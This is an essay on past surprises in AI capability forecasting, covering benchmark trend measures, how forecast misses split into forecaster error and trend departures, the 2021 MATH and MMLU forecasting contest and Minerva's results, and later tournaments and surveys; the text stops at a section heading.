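# What past surprises in AI capability say about predicting extreme AI outcomes

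## What counts as a surprise, and what could cause one

In 2022 the superforecasters in a large tournament, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, gave a 2.3% chance to something that happened in July 2025: AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Subject experts in the same tournament had done a little better, at 8.6%, according to the organisers' own review, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

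Forecasting AI progress means estimating, usually as a probability, what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. Over the past decade, AI systems have repeatedly done things years before most forecasters expected, and people interpret this record in two ways. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, treats it as confirmation that AI capabilities are very hard to forecast, which leaves institutions less time to prepare than they think they have. The other interpretation is that progress was fairly regular and people predicted it badly. The writer Benjamin Todd takes something like this view of his own misses in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), where he attributes his slow forecasts mainly to two mistakes about trends and reports that he did better after correcting them. If progress itself is erratic, an extreme outcome could arrive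 without warning however careful the forecasters are, but if the forecasters are at fault, better methods could remove much of the surprise.

Here, a capability surprise is an AI result that forecasters had considered unlikely or expected much later. The forecast must have been recorded before the result, so astonishment afterward isn't enough.

### Measures, trends and forecasts

Most of the recorded forecasts concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems, usually by the percentage done correctly. Once the best models approach 100%, a benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, so tracking progress over a longer period requires combining several benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many of them into one score per model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet,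 from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

Tests of different difficulty can share a scale because of a model borrowed from educational testing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) spells it out for a companion index of mathematics benchmarks. The chance that model i answers question j correctly is

σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j))

where θ_i is the model's ability, b_j the question's difficulty, a_j how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Fitting these numbers to the results puts models that took different tests on one scale, provided that the tests overlap enough. The formula also makes ability proportional to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), for any one question. On a log-odds scale, scores near 0% and 100% are not squeezed together as they are in plain percentages.

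METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a more tangible unit called the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times skilled people on most of its hundred-odd software tasks, fits a curve to each model's success rate against those times, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This figure describes the difficulty of the tasks, not the model's own working time, since the model usually works several times faster than a person.

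A trend is a curve that someone has fitted to past results, and extrapolating it means reading the curve at a later date. The choice of curve matters. Epoch AI tried eight kinds on its measures, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. On any single measure where progress had sped up, several of the accelerating curves predicted later data about equally well.

A trend can break through a level jump, which is a one-off rise above the line followed by progress at the old rate, or through a slope change, which is a lasting change in the rate. A forecast that keeps using the old line is off by a constant amount after a level jump, but its error grows every year after a slope change. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI rises 6 points a year for ordinary language models and 14 for reasoning models, which are trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through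 a problem at length before answering. A forecaster still using the slower rate would fall a further 8 points behind each year.

Useful forecasts are probabilistic, meaning they spread belief over many outcomes. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, people predict when AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous problems in mathematics. In one snapshot of Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability...* (2024), 17 forecasters together put about a quarter of their probability before 2030, half before December 2035 (the median) and three quarters before August 2045. An outcome's percentile is the share of probability that the forecast had placed below it, so a solution in 2028 would fall in the lowest quarter. When people forecast scores instead of dates, faster progress falls in the higher percentiles.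 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who found benchmark results in "the far right tail" of what his forecasters had predicted.

One result at the 98th percentile proves little, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see results that high on one question in fifty. Several in the same direction are stronger evidence of miscalibration, but less strong than they seem, because AI questions are not independent and a single burst of progress can exceed a dozen forecasts at once. The title of superforecaster is also limited evidence of skill at forecasting AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the superforecasters on the institute's AI panel earned the title in geopolitical tournaments.

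### Splitting a miss in two

Let M be the median forecast of a score, T the score that the earlier trend implied for the same date, and Y the score that AI systems reached. Then

Y − M = (T − M) + (Y − T)

T − M is forecaster error, the part of the miss due to the forecast differing from what the trend implied. Y − T is the departure from trend. A sudden departure is a discontinuity, and its natural unit is years of progress at the earlier rate. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), from the research project AI Impacts, uses this measure for a large collection of historical cases.

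Suppose the best score on some benchmark was 8% two years ago, 10% last year and 20% today. The median forecast for two years from now is 30%, but the models then score 50%, so the forecast misses by 20 points. How much of that miss was a break from the trend, and how much was the forecast's failure to follow the trend, depends on how one extrapolates from the earlier scores.

| Rule for extending the trend | T | Forecaster error (T − M) | Departure from trend (Y − T) | Departure in years of progress |
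|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat last year's gain, in percentage points | 40% | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Repeat the two-year average gain, in percentage points | 32% | 2 | 18 | 3.0 |
| Repeat last year's gain, in log-odds | 56% | 26 | −6 | −0.3 |
| Repeat the two-year average gain, in log-odds | 42% | 12 | 8 | 0.6 |

If the trend is the two-year average gain in percentage points, the forecasters made almost no error and the field jumped three years ahead of the trend. If it is last year's gain in log-odds, the models fell slightly short of the trend, so the forecasters' error accounts for more than the whole miss. The equation holds for any T, so it can't show which row to use. To help choose, we can fit each candidate line to the early results in older data and check how well it predicts the later ones. Epoch AI does this, mostly predicting six months ahead.

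Scale is easy to get wrong in practice. One of the two mistakes Todd admits is failing to see that, under steady progress on a log curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who expects 10% to become 12% is implicitly predicting a slowdown.

GPT-5 shows how much the choice of line can matter with real data. It scored 150.0 on the ECI in August 2025. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models gives 150.1 for that date, so the departure is almost zero. The line for non-reasoning models stood at 135.6 in late February 2025. Extending it at 6 points a year gives about 138 for August, so the departure is about 12 points, or roughly two years of progress at that rate. But it would be unfair to judge forecasters against the reasoning line, because Epoch AI fitted it in September 2026 to data that included GPT-5 itself, and T ought to come from what people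 could have known when they made their forecasts. Todd recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, and that his forecasts often landed halfway between the two lines.

Even the estimated date of the break depends on how the trend is fitted. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put it in April 2024, months before the first reasoning models came out. Whether a model is above the trend can also depend on the success rate used. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend at 50% success, but on or slightly below it at 80%.

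The name "forecaster error" is also slightly unfair, because a forecaster may have good reasons to depart from the trend. If a forecaster correctly foresees a break, T − M will be large, but an equally large Y − T of the opposite sign will cancel it, leaving no miss.

### Where the gap can come from

Some surprises are entirely forecaster error, because the trend was there and forecasters either missed it or didn't believe it. There is some evidence that this is common. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes part of the algorithm's success to easy questions about slow-moving quantities, so the comparison is weaker evidence about AI.

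The measure may hide gradual gains. If a benchmark gives credit only for a perfect final answer, models can improve at the intermediate steps for years while their scores stay near zero, and then the scores rise sharply. Y − T is large on that benchmark but might be small on a finer-grained one. Measures also fail at the top of their range. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

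When researchers apply a new technique to one field, results there can jump well above a previously accurate trend, while progress in neighbouring fields continues as before. Extrapolating the trend can't predict such a jump, but people familiar with the research might anticipate it.

The rate of progress may change across many fields at once. This is hard to recognise early, because one unusually high result fits a one-time jump and the start of faster progress equally well. After Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview, the forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* argued that the company had made at least half a year's normal progress in two months, and asked whether this was a temporary boost or the beginning of a faster trend.

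Progress that is not yet public can also cause surprise. Outsiders base their trend lines on released models, but laboratories' internal work is further along. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes how Anthropic's partners were using Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before it became public. The forecasts reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) still pointed to about 2035 just before the announcement, when the proof already existed. In such cases, part of the apparent sudden departure from the trend comes from the delay between a result and its release.

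### Black swan, dragon king, foreseeable trend

Failing to predict an extreme event is different from missing a benchmark score by 20 points. Three competing descriptions of extreme events differ on how much warning to expect.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former trader, gave the best-known definition of an extreme surprise, which he calls a black swan. *Prologue to The Black Swan* (2007) defines it as an event that nothing in the past convincingly points to, that has an extreme impact, and that people afterwards explain in ways that make it seem predictable. His examples include the First World War and the spread of the internet. *On the Plumage of Birds*, a later edition of the same text, adds that a black swan is "not an objective phenomenon", since the attacks of September 11, 2001 were one for the victims but not for the perpetrators. By that standard, a result known inside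 a laboratory could be a black swan for everybody else. Taleb thinks trying to predict such events is naive and advises becoming robust to them instead. His point about hindsight also applies to judging whether an AI result broke a trend, because once the result is known, somebody can nearly always find a curve that fits it.

Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial crashes, proposed the dragon king as a direct rebuttal. In many systems the sizes of events follow a power law, P(x) ∝ 1/x^(1+μ), under which a great earthquake starts the same way as a small one and can't be told apart from it in advance. Sornette (2009) argues in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* that some extremes are too large even for that curve. Paris is several times bigger than the distribution of other French cities implies, and the final rupture of a loaded material releases far more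 energy than any of the small cracks before it. Such events have a mechanism of their own, typically a feedback that amplifies itself as the system nears a tipping point, and this mechanism may leave signs beforehand. Ignoring it can make crashes seem far too unlikely. If the stock market falls 10% in a day about once in four years, and the days are independent, three such days in a row should come about once in 4 million years. In a crash the days are not independent, because each fall makes another more likely. Sornette admits that no single method identifies a dragon king, that the evidence for earthquakes is disputed, and that his market model predicts when a bubble will end but not whether it will end in a crash. He restated the idea in *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025).

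On the third description, the extreme event is the continuation of a visible trend. In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy observed that computers had passed humans at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they should pass humans at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recalls that mathematicians took this for a joke, since he had only two data points, and now judges the estimate conservative. This is weak evidence for the method, because people remember the two-point extrapolations that came true. Still, the date was more useful than most expert opinion of the time, and it required no theory of how machines would do mathematics. But the method needs earlier events of the same kind to extrapolate from, and there are none for an outcome that has never happened.

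## The MATH and MMLU forecasts of 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave a probability distribution for each date, so Steinhardt could later check how far off their central estimates were and how unlikely they had thought the real result.

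MATH and MMLU are benchmarks for language models. MATH consists of 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions, each with one final answer that a program can check. For *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gave six university students an hour to solve 20 of the problems without a calculator. One who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. The best language model got 6.9% on the full test. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. Random guessing scores about 25% on it, and the best model in August 2021 scored about 50%.

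The other two benchmarks came from computer vision. Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether image classifiers still work on pictures altered to fool them, and Something Something v2 tests video recognition.

| Benchmark | Central forecast for June 2022 | Result | Where the result fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far above the 90% interval |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | Above the 90% interval |
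| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Low, but inside the interval |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | High, but inside the interval |

A 90% interval is the range that a forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the result. On four independent questions, a well-calibrated forecaster would see two or more results fall outside their intervals only about 5% of the time. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had considered even a score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely.

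Steinhardt had thought the forecasters were too bold. They expected MATH accuracy to reach 21% in June 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, and when he saw the 2025 figure, he wasn't sure the top of his own range would have included 50%. A model reached 50% three years earlier than they had forecast.

The model was Google's Minerva, which Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) announced on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts resolved. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence. Had Google waited one more day, the best published score would still have been 6.9%, and the forecasts would have looked almost 6 points too high. The underestimate would still have shown up a year later, when the best score was 69.6% and the 2021 forecast was 21%. But because the best score rises in jumps, checking it on one day a year is a noisy way to measure forecast accuracy.

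### The miss in log-odds

In percentage points, the forecasters expected a gain of 5.8 and the models gained 43.4, or 7.5 times as much. Percentage points exaggerate the difference when scores start near zero, though. In log-odds, the three scores are:

- 6.9% → ln(0.069/0.931) = −2.60
- 12.7% → ln(0.127/0.873) = −1.93
- 50.3% → ln(0.503/0.497) = 0.01

The forecasters therefore expected a gain of about 0.7 units, and the actual gain was about 2.6, nearly four times as large. This means they expected the odds of a correct answer to roughly double in a year, but the odds rose almost fourteenfold. The change of scale halves the ratio of actual to expected progress, but the forecast was still far too low.

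On MMLU, forecasters expected a gain of 0.29 units from a starting score of 49.8%, and the actual gain was 0.74, about two and a half times as much. The forecast was too low by 0.44 units on MMLU and 1.94 on MATH. Both results fell outside the 90% interval, so the forecasters must have been very confident about MMLU for an error less than a quarter the size to fall outside it.

### How Minerva reached 50%

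Minerva began as PaLM, Google's general-purpose language model, whose largest version has 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues continued its training on a dataset of 38.5 billion tokens, or word fragments, from mathematical web pages and research preprints (*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, 2022). Google's team wrote its text-collection tools to keep formulas, which the tools used for earlier models often threw away.

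Minerva also writes out a solution step by step before it states an answer, following the example of four solved problems in its prompt. This idea was not new, but it had looked unpromising in 2021, when Hendrycks and colleagues found that writing out steps first made their models less accurate.

The last technique is majority voting. The researchers had the model solve each problem 64 times with some randomness, grouped the solutions by final answer, and kept the most common answer. This works because a problem usually has many possible wrong answers and few right ones, so the wrong answers split the vote. The right answer can win even if the model reaches it only a third of the time, as long as its errors are scattered.

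The paper's scores for the largest model make it possible to see roughly what each change contributed.

| Stage | MATH score | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best published result before Minerva | 6.9% | – | – |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 8.8% | 1.9 | 0.26 |
| Minerva, one answer per problem | 33.6% | 24.8 | 1.66 |
| Minerva, majority of 64 answers | 50.3% | 16.7 | 0.69 |

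More than 60% of the log-odds gain came from the extra mathematical training, and about a quarter came from voting. The table has no separate row for the effect of writing out steps. PaLM also had the worked examples but scored only 8.8%, so the technique seems to have needed a model trained on enough mathematics to use it.

Model size contributed surprisingly little. GPT-3 had scored around 5% on MATH in 2021. The smallest Minerva model, with about 8 billion parameters, is a twentieth the size of GPT-3, but it scored 14.1% when it gave one answer per problem, already above the crowd's forecast, and 25.4% when it gave many and the most common was used.

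Lewkowycz and colleagues looked in several ways for signs that the model had memorised the test, mostly using the 62-billion-parameter version. They searched the training web pages for the 100 problems on which that version's votes agreed most strongly, and found none of them. They also changed the wording or the numbers in twenty problems that it had solved, and its accuracy showed no clear bias towards the originals. A smaller worry is that the scoring checks only final answers. In a hand-checked sample, about 8% of the correct answers rested on faulty reasoning, rising to 30% on the hardest problems. The true score was therefore probably a little under 50%, which hardly changes the size of the forecasting error.

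The researchers also tested davinci-002, OpenAI's latest public model at the time, and it scored 19.1%. Nobody had published a comparable MATH result for it, so the published record had stayed at 6.9% while a model that anyone could use was nearly three times better. That difference accounts for 1.2 of the 2.6 units in log-odds, so part of what looked like one leap on 30 June was earlier progress that no one had measured.

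### Surprising progress or bad forecasters

Steinhardt asked whether progress had been surprising or the forecasters had been bad, and he returned to the question in a 2022 talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* There were reasons to suspect that the forecasters were at fault.

The prizes were small. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, spread over four years and 60 to 70 participants, which Steinhardt calculated to be about $20 per person per question. The 2022 questions paid less than that because later years carried bigger prizes. Only $3,000 of the contest's $30,000 went to the six questions for 2022, two of which concerned computing power. An even split would have given the average forecaster about $8 for predicting MATH.

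Another problem was that Hypermind's interface limited the standard deviation people could enter, so on some questions forecasters couldn't express how unsure they were. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, complained about this when he posted his predictions in 2021, well before the results. But the limit can't explain the MATH miss. Lifland hadn't used the full width allowed on that question, and he thought it about 90% likely that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even with a better interface. For MMLU, he gave a 40% chance that wider tails would have brought the result inside his interval. This fits the log-odds comparison, where the MMLU forecast had a narrow interval and missed by a modest amount.

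Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, also expected much slower progress than occurred. Steinhardt had separately paid the group about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, and they used software that put no limit on the shape of the distribution. The score that Minerva reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. Lifland belonged to Samotsvety, so his forecast and the group's are not fully independent evidence.

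Steinhardt also believed that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the crowd. He had expected less progress than the forecasters did, even though he usually expected more than his colleagues, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because models were nowhere near solving it. None of this was a recorded forecast. A year later he partly took the claim back. He had been comparing the crowd's written probabilities with what researchers said in casual conversation, and researchers who made formal forecasts turned out to do fairly well.

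The best argument against the forecasters is about the base rate, or how often something has happened in similar cases. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, replied to Steinhardt that scores on a new benchmark often rise very quickly, and gave LAMBADA as an example. LAMBADA asks a model to guess the last word of a passage, which people can do only if they have read more than the final sentence. *The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) introduced the test that June and reported that none of the leading language models it tried scored above 1%. In October, *Broad Context Language Modeling as Reading Comprehension* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2016) raised the best score from 7.3% to 49% by treating the task as reading comprehension, with the model picking a word that already appears in the passage.

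That is a gain of 2.5 log-odds units in less than a year, almost the same as on MATH and from almost the same starting point. In both cases, a group of researchers found a better approach to a test that others had barely attempted. Anyone could have looked this up in August 2021. Lifland accepted the criticism, and in *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022* he lists neglecting this base rate among his mistakes, along with underestimating how many easy improvements people would find once GPT-3 had drawn them to language models. He also cites SuperGLUE, a set of language tests on which models passed human performance in about a year and a half.

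Still, Evans admitted that he thought of LAMBADA after seeing the MATH result, and people are more likely to remember benchmarks on which models improved quickly. There was also a reason to think MATH was different, because its creators had written that larger models were solving most other text-based tasks but not this one.

### How much was a departure from trend

In August 2021, forecasters had no trend in MATH scores over time to extrapolate, because the dataset was about half a year old and the published results all came from one paper. Even in July 2022, when Steinhardt calculated a historical rate of progress, he had only two data points, and Minerva was one of them.

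Hendrycks and colleagues did have a trend across model sizes, and they estimated that models would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40% on MATH, about 67 trillion trillion times as many as the largest GPT-2. One can roughly recover this figure from their scores. GPT-2 improved from 5.4% to 6.9% as its size grew fifteenfold, from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, another 33 points would take about 26 more tenfold increases. The trend was unreliable, because GPT-3, though far larger, scored lower than the best GPT-2 (it had not had the extra mathematical training that the GPT-2 models got).

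Yet the trend line predicted the effect of model size well. Extended to 540 billion parameters, it gives about 10%, and PaLM, at that size, scored 8.8%. If we take 10% as T, the score that the trend implied, the forecasters were slightly more optimistic than the trend, at 12.7%. The actual score was about 40 points above T, which is more than the forecasters' whole miss.

Comparing MATH with LAMBADA leads to the opposite conclusion. If accuracy on MATH had gained as much in log-odds as accuracy on LAMBADA did, it would have risen from 6.9% to about 47%. With that as T, forecaster error explains nearly the whole miss, and Minerva scored only about 3 points above what people should have expected.

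The first reading is closer to the truth for the central forecast. One precedent is not enough to make a jump to 47% the most likely outcome, and in 2021 the specific evidence pointed to slow progress, because bigger models barely improved accuracy and writing out steps reduced it. There was only a faint hint that better data might matter. Hendrycks and colleagues found that extra mathematical training let a model with 0.1 billion parameters match one 130 times larger, but both scored only around 5%. So most of the 37.6-point gap was a real departure from anything that could reasonably be called a trend.

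The forecasters' own mistake was giving too little probability to high scores. LAMBADA was good evidence that a score could jump to 50% within a year, and forecasts for a new benchmark that few people have tried should cover a wide range of scores. Evans suggested that even a score of 80% should have had more than a 5% chance. That may be too generous, but giving almost no probability to anything above 20% was indefensible given what people knew at the time. The departure can't be measured in years of progress, because there was no earlier yearly rate to divide it by.

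MMLU is a simpler case because no single trick aimed at the test produced the result. The 67.5% came from Chinchilla, which DeepMind published in March 2022. Its predecessor, Gopher, had four times as many parameters and scored 60.0% in December 2021, already above the forecast for June 2022.

### The second round

Steinhardt made his own predictions for June 2023 and published his reasoning beforehand. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes an hour-long meeting in which his research group approached the question in several ways and then combined the answers.

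For MATH, they first listed possible sources of improvement and guessed how much each might add. Replacing voting with a better way to choose among Minerva's answers might add 8 points and conceivably 25, because the 62-billion-parameter version produced a sound solution somewhere among 256 attempts on at least 68% of the problems. More training might add about 5 points, since the largest Minerva had not completed one full pass through its mathematical dataset. They then calculated that continuing at the pace of the previous 16 months would give 85%. But scores on other benchmarks had tended to rise steeply and then slow down, so Steinhardt assumed 60% of the earlier pace, which gives 71%. He also counted how often major language-model papers appeared and put the chance of no significant progress at about 12%.

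After adjusting slightly towards the Metaculus crowd, he gave a median of 73% for MATH, with a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of a score above 90%. His median for MMLU was 82%.

The results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, the latter from GPT-4. Steinhardt (2023), in his review of the round, *AI forecasting two years in*, places them at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecast distributions. He reports that Metaculus did slightly better than he did and that the Hypermind forecasters came last, with the MMLU result again far outside their predicted range.

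That Hypermind miss is a clear case of forecaster error. In July 2022 the platform's median forecast for MMLU in June 2023 was 72.5%. But Minerva had already scored 75.0% on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up a third of MMLU, where Chinchilla had scored 54.9%. Substituting Minerva's published score for Chinchilla's on those subjects adds 6.7 points to Chinchilla's overall score and gives 74.2%, which is already above the forecasters' median for a year later. Steinhardt had pointed this out publicly a month before the forecasts closed.

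The reason forecasters missed again is less certain. One participant suggested that traders on Hypermind were less informed, and that the platform's display of current scores pulled their estimates down. The same participant had skipped the MMLU question in another contest after learning GPT-4's result many months before the public did, so a few people already knew the answer and did not have to forecast it.

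Steinhardt's better performance is encouraging but, as he notes, it is based on only two questions. Both results fell near the middle of quite wide distributions, and someone whose intervals were much too wide would have passed the same test. The questions had also become easier to forecast, because there were more past results to go on and a list of known techniques that hadn't yet been combined. The paper that reported the 69.6% on MATH also reported a method that scored about 10 points higher, but it didn't count because its training had used forbidden data. If it had counted, the result would have been above his median instead of below it.

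His reasoning held up fairly well, which is stronger evidence than the percentiles. He had expected a bigger or better-trained model and improvements to step-by-step solutions, and he estimates that these explain most of the gain. He forgot that new models would also train on more data. Progress also slowed, as he had assumed. MATH scores rose by 0.8 log-odds units in the year after Minerva, compared with 2.6 in the 16 months before. This looks more like a one-time jump than a lasting change of pace, though three data points are too few to be sure.

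He also changed his mind about who forecasts well. As far as he could judge before the questions resolved, AI experts had done better than superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. He concluded that experts can be accurate if they practise and have some reason to try.

The Metaculus crowd, which had learned the most from the first miss, still forecast too low over a longer period. In July 2022 its median for MATH in June 2025 was 88%. Barnett's (2021) question on the same site, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025, half a year before the forecast date. The seven-point miss means that models failed on less than half as many problems as the crowd had expected, about 5% rather than 12%. In log-odds, the crowd predicted only about two-thirds of the gain since Minerva.

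## Forecasting contests since 2022: misses in both directions

Before most of the questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had resolved, Steinhardt judged that AI experts had forecast better than the superforecasters. The results now support his judgment on AI, but not on the tournament as a whole. In later contests, people also forecast revenue, public opinion and the risk of misuse, and their forecasts were sometimes too high.

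### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

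By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results. One of the benchmarks involved, QuALITY, tests reading comprehension on long passages.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
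| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

An expert who gave the MMLU result a 25% chance did not blunder, since events with that probability happen one time in four. But all four results showed faster progress than forecast. If the results were independent, all four would happen in about one in 500 tournaments under the experts' probabilities, and about one in 32,000 under the superforecasters'. But a burst of progress in language models raises all four together. If a single cause determined all of them, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, which is 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. So the experts may have been moderately unlucky, while the superforecasters look wrong even under this assumption, which is the most favorable to them.

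The experts' lead disappeared across all 38 questions, most of which were not about AI. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Part of the reason is that experts were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air was 0.60 million tonnes a year, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their greater accuracy on AI could therefore come partly from a general tendency to expect technology to advance.

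Individual forecasters beat neither trend extrapolation nor a simpler algorithm that assumed nothing would change. The no-change algorithm would have done terribly on MATH, but it did well overall because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to narrowly beat the no-change algorithm but not trend extrapolation.

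### The AI Digest survey for 2025

In late 2024 AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments to the public, invited its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The 421 respondents were not a representative sample. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, found that 73% claimed some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so this group was more likely than most to overestimate progress.

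Survey respondents forecast scores on five benchmarks. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, on which a score of 1 matches a strong human solution. SWE-bench Verified tests models on repairing real software, Cybench on professional hacking competitions, OSWorld on simple computer tasks, and FrontierMath on very hard mathematics. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a reasoning model called o3, which sharply raised two of the starting scores.

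| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Result minus forecast, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% | −0.55 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +1.03 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +0.57 |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.03 |

The miss on OSWorld is nearly twice the miss on SWE-bench Verified in percentage points but about equal in log-odds, so the overestimate deserves as much attention as the underestimate. The RE-Bench forecast is close to the reported result, but that result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems. Two other strong models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, had no published score and might have done better.

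Several respondents defended their high forecasts for SWE-bench Verified with reasons that Epoch AI still finds sound: reasoning models suit coding tasks, companies compete on this benchmark, and scores usually rise fast once they pass the middle of the range. All of this was true, but models gained only half as much in log-odds as the median forecaster expected after o3. Flawed questions probably don't explain the shortfall, since Epoch AI puts the error rate at 5 to 10%. In Epoch AI's own runs, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, so the forecast amounted to expecting a single model to solve as many problems as all of them had solved together.

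On Cybench, some respondents said the benchmark was hard and did not extrapolate the trend. Others expected companies not to publish high scores, because skill at hacking invites scrutiny. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* explains that the organisers also mistakenly told respondents the record was 35%, when the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. If the median forecaster had expected the same gain in log-odds from 45%, the forecast would have been 71% instead of 62%, and the miss would have been about two-fifths smaller in log-odds.

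The revenue forecast missed in a similar way, but by more. Respondents predicted the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning the latest month's revenue times twelve. Their median was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI numbers from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. A forecast of $16 billion implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated figure therefore accounts for roughly half of the miss in proportional terms. The other half came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew 4.8 times in a year and many respondents had reasoned from a past rate of two or three times.

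Forecasters also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", and it did. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent new kinds of threat. That may well be right, but a model could also reach "high" by giving real help to someone with basic training, and respondents underrated this possibility. Still, giving 30% to something that happened is a mild error. They gave 60% and 65% to increases in the cybersecurity and model autonomy ratings, and both happened. The forecasts were also partly about company policy, since OpenAI sets the levels itself and dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before the end of the year.

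But forecasters overestimated how much public concern would rise. About 0.45% of Americans had named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. Some forecasters who gave much higher figures had expected job losses and safety worries to lead more people to name AI.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third out of the 421 participants. She reviewed her forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found that she had overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and badly underestimated revenue, which she had forecast at $17 billion. She noted that people are usually said to make the opposite mistakes, underestimating benchmark progress and overestimating usefulness. She raised her revenue forecast for the three companies to $110 billion for December 2026.

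### The LEAP panel and Todd's review

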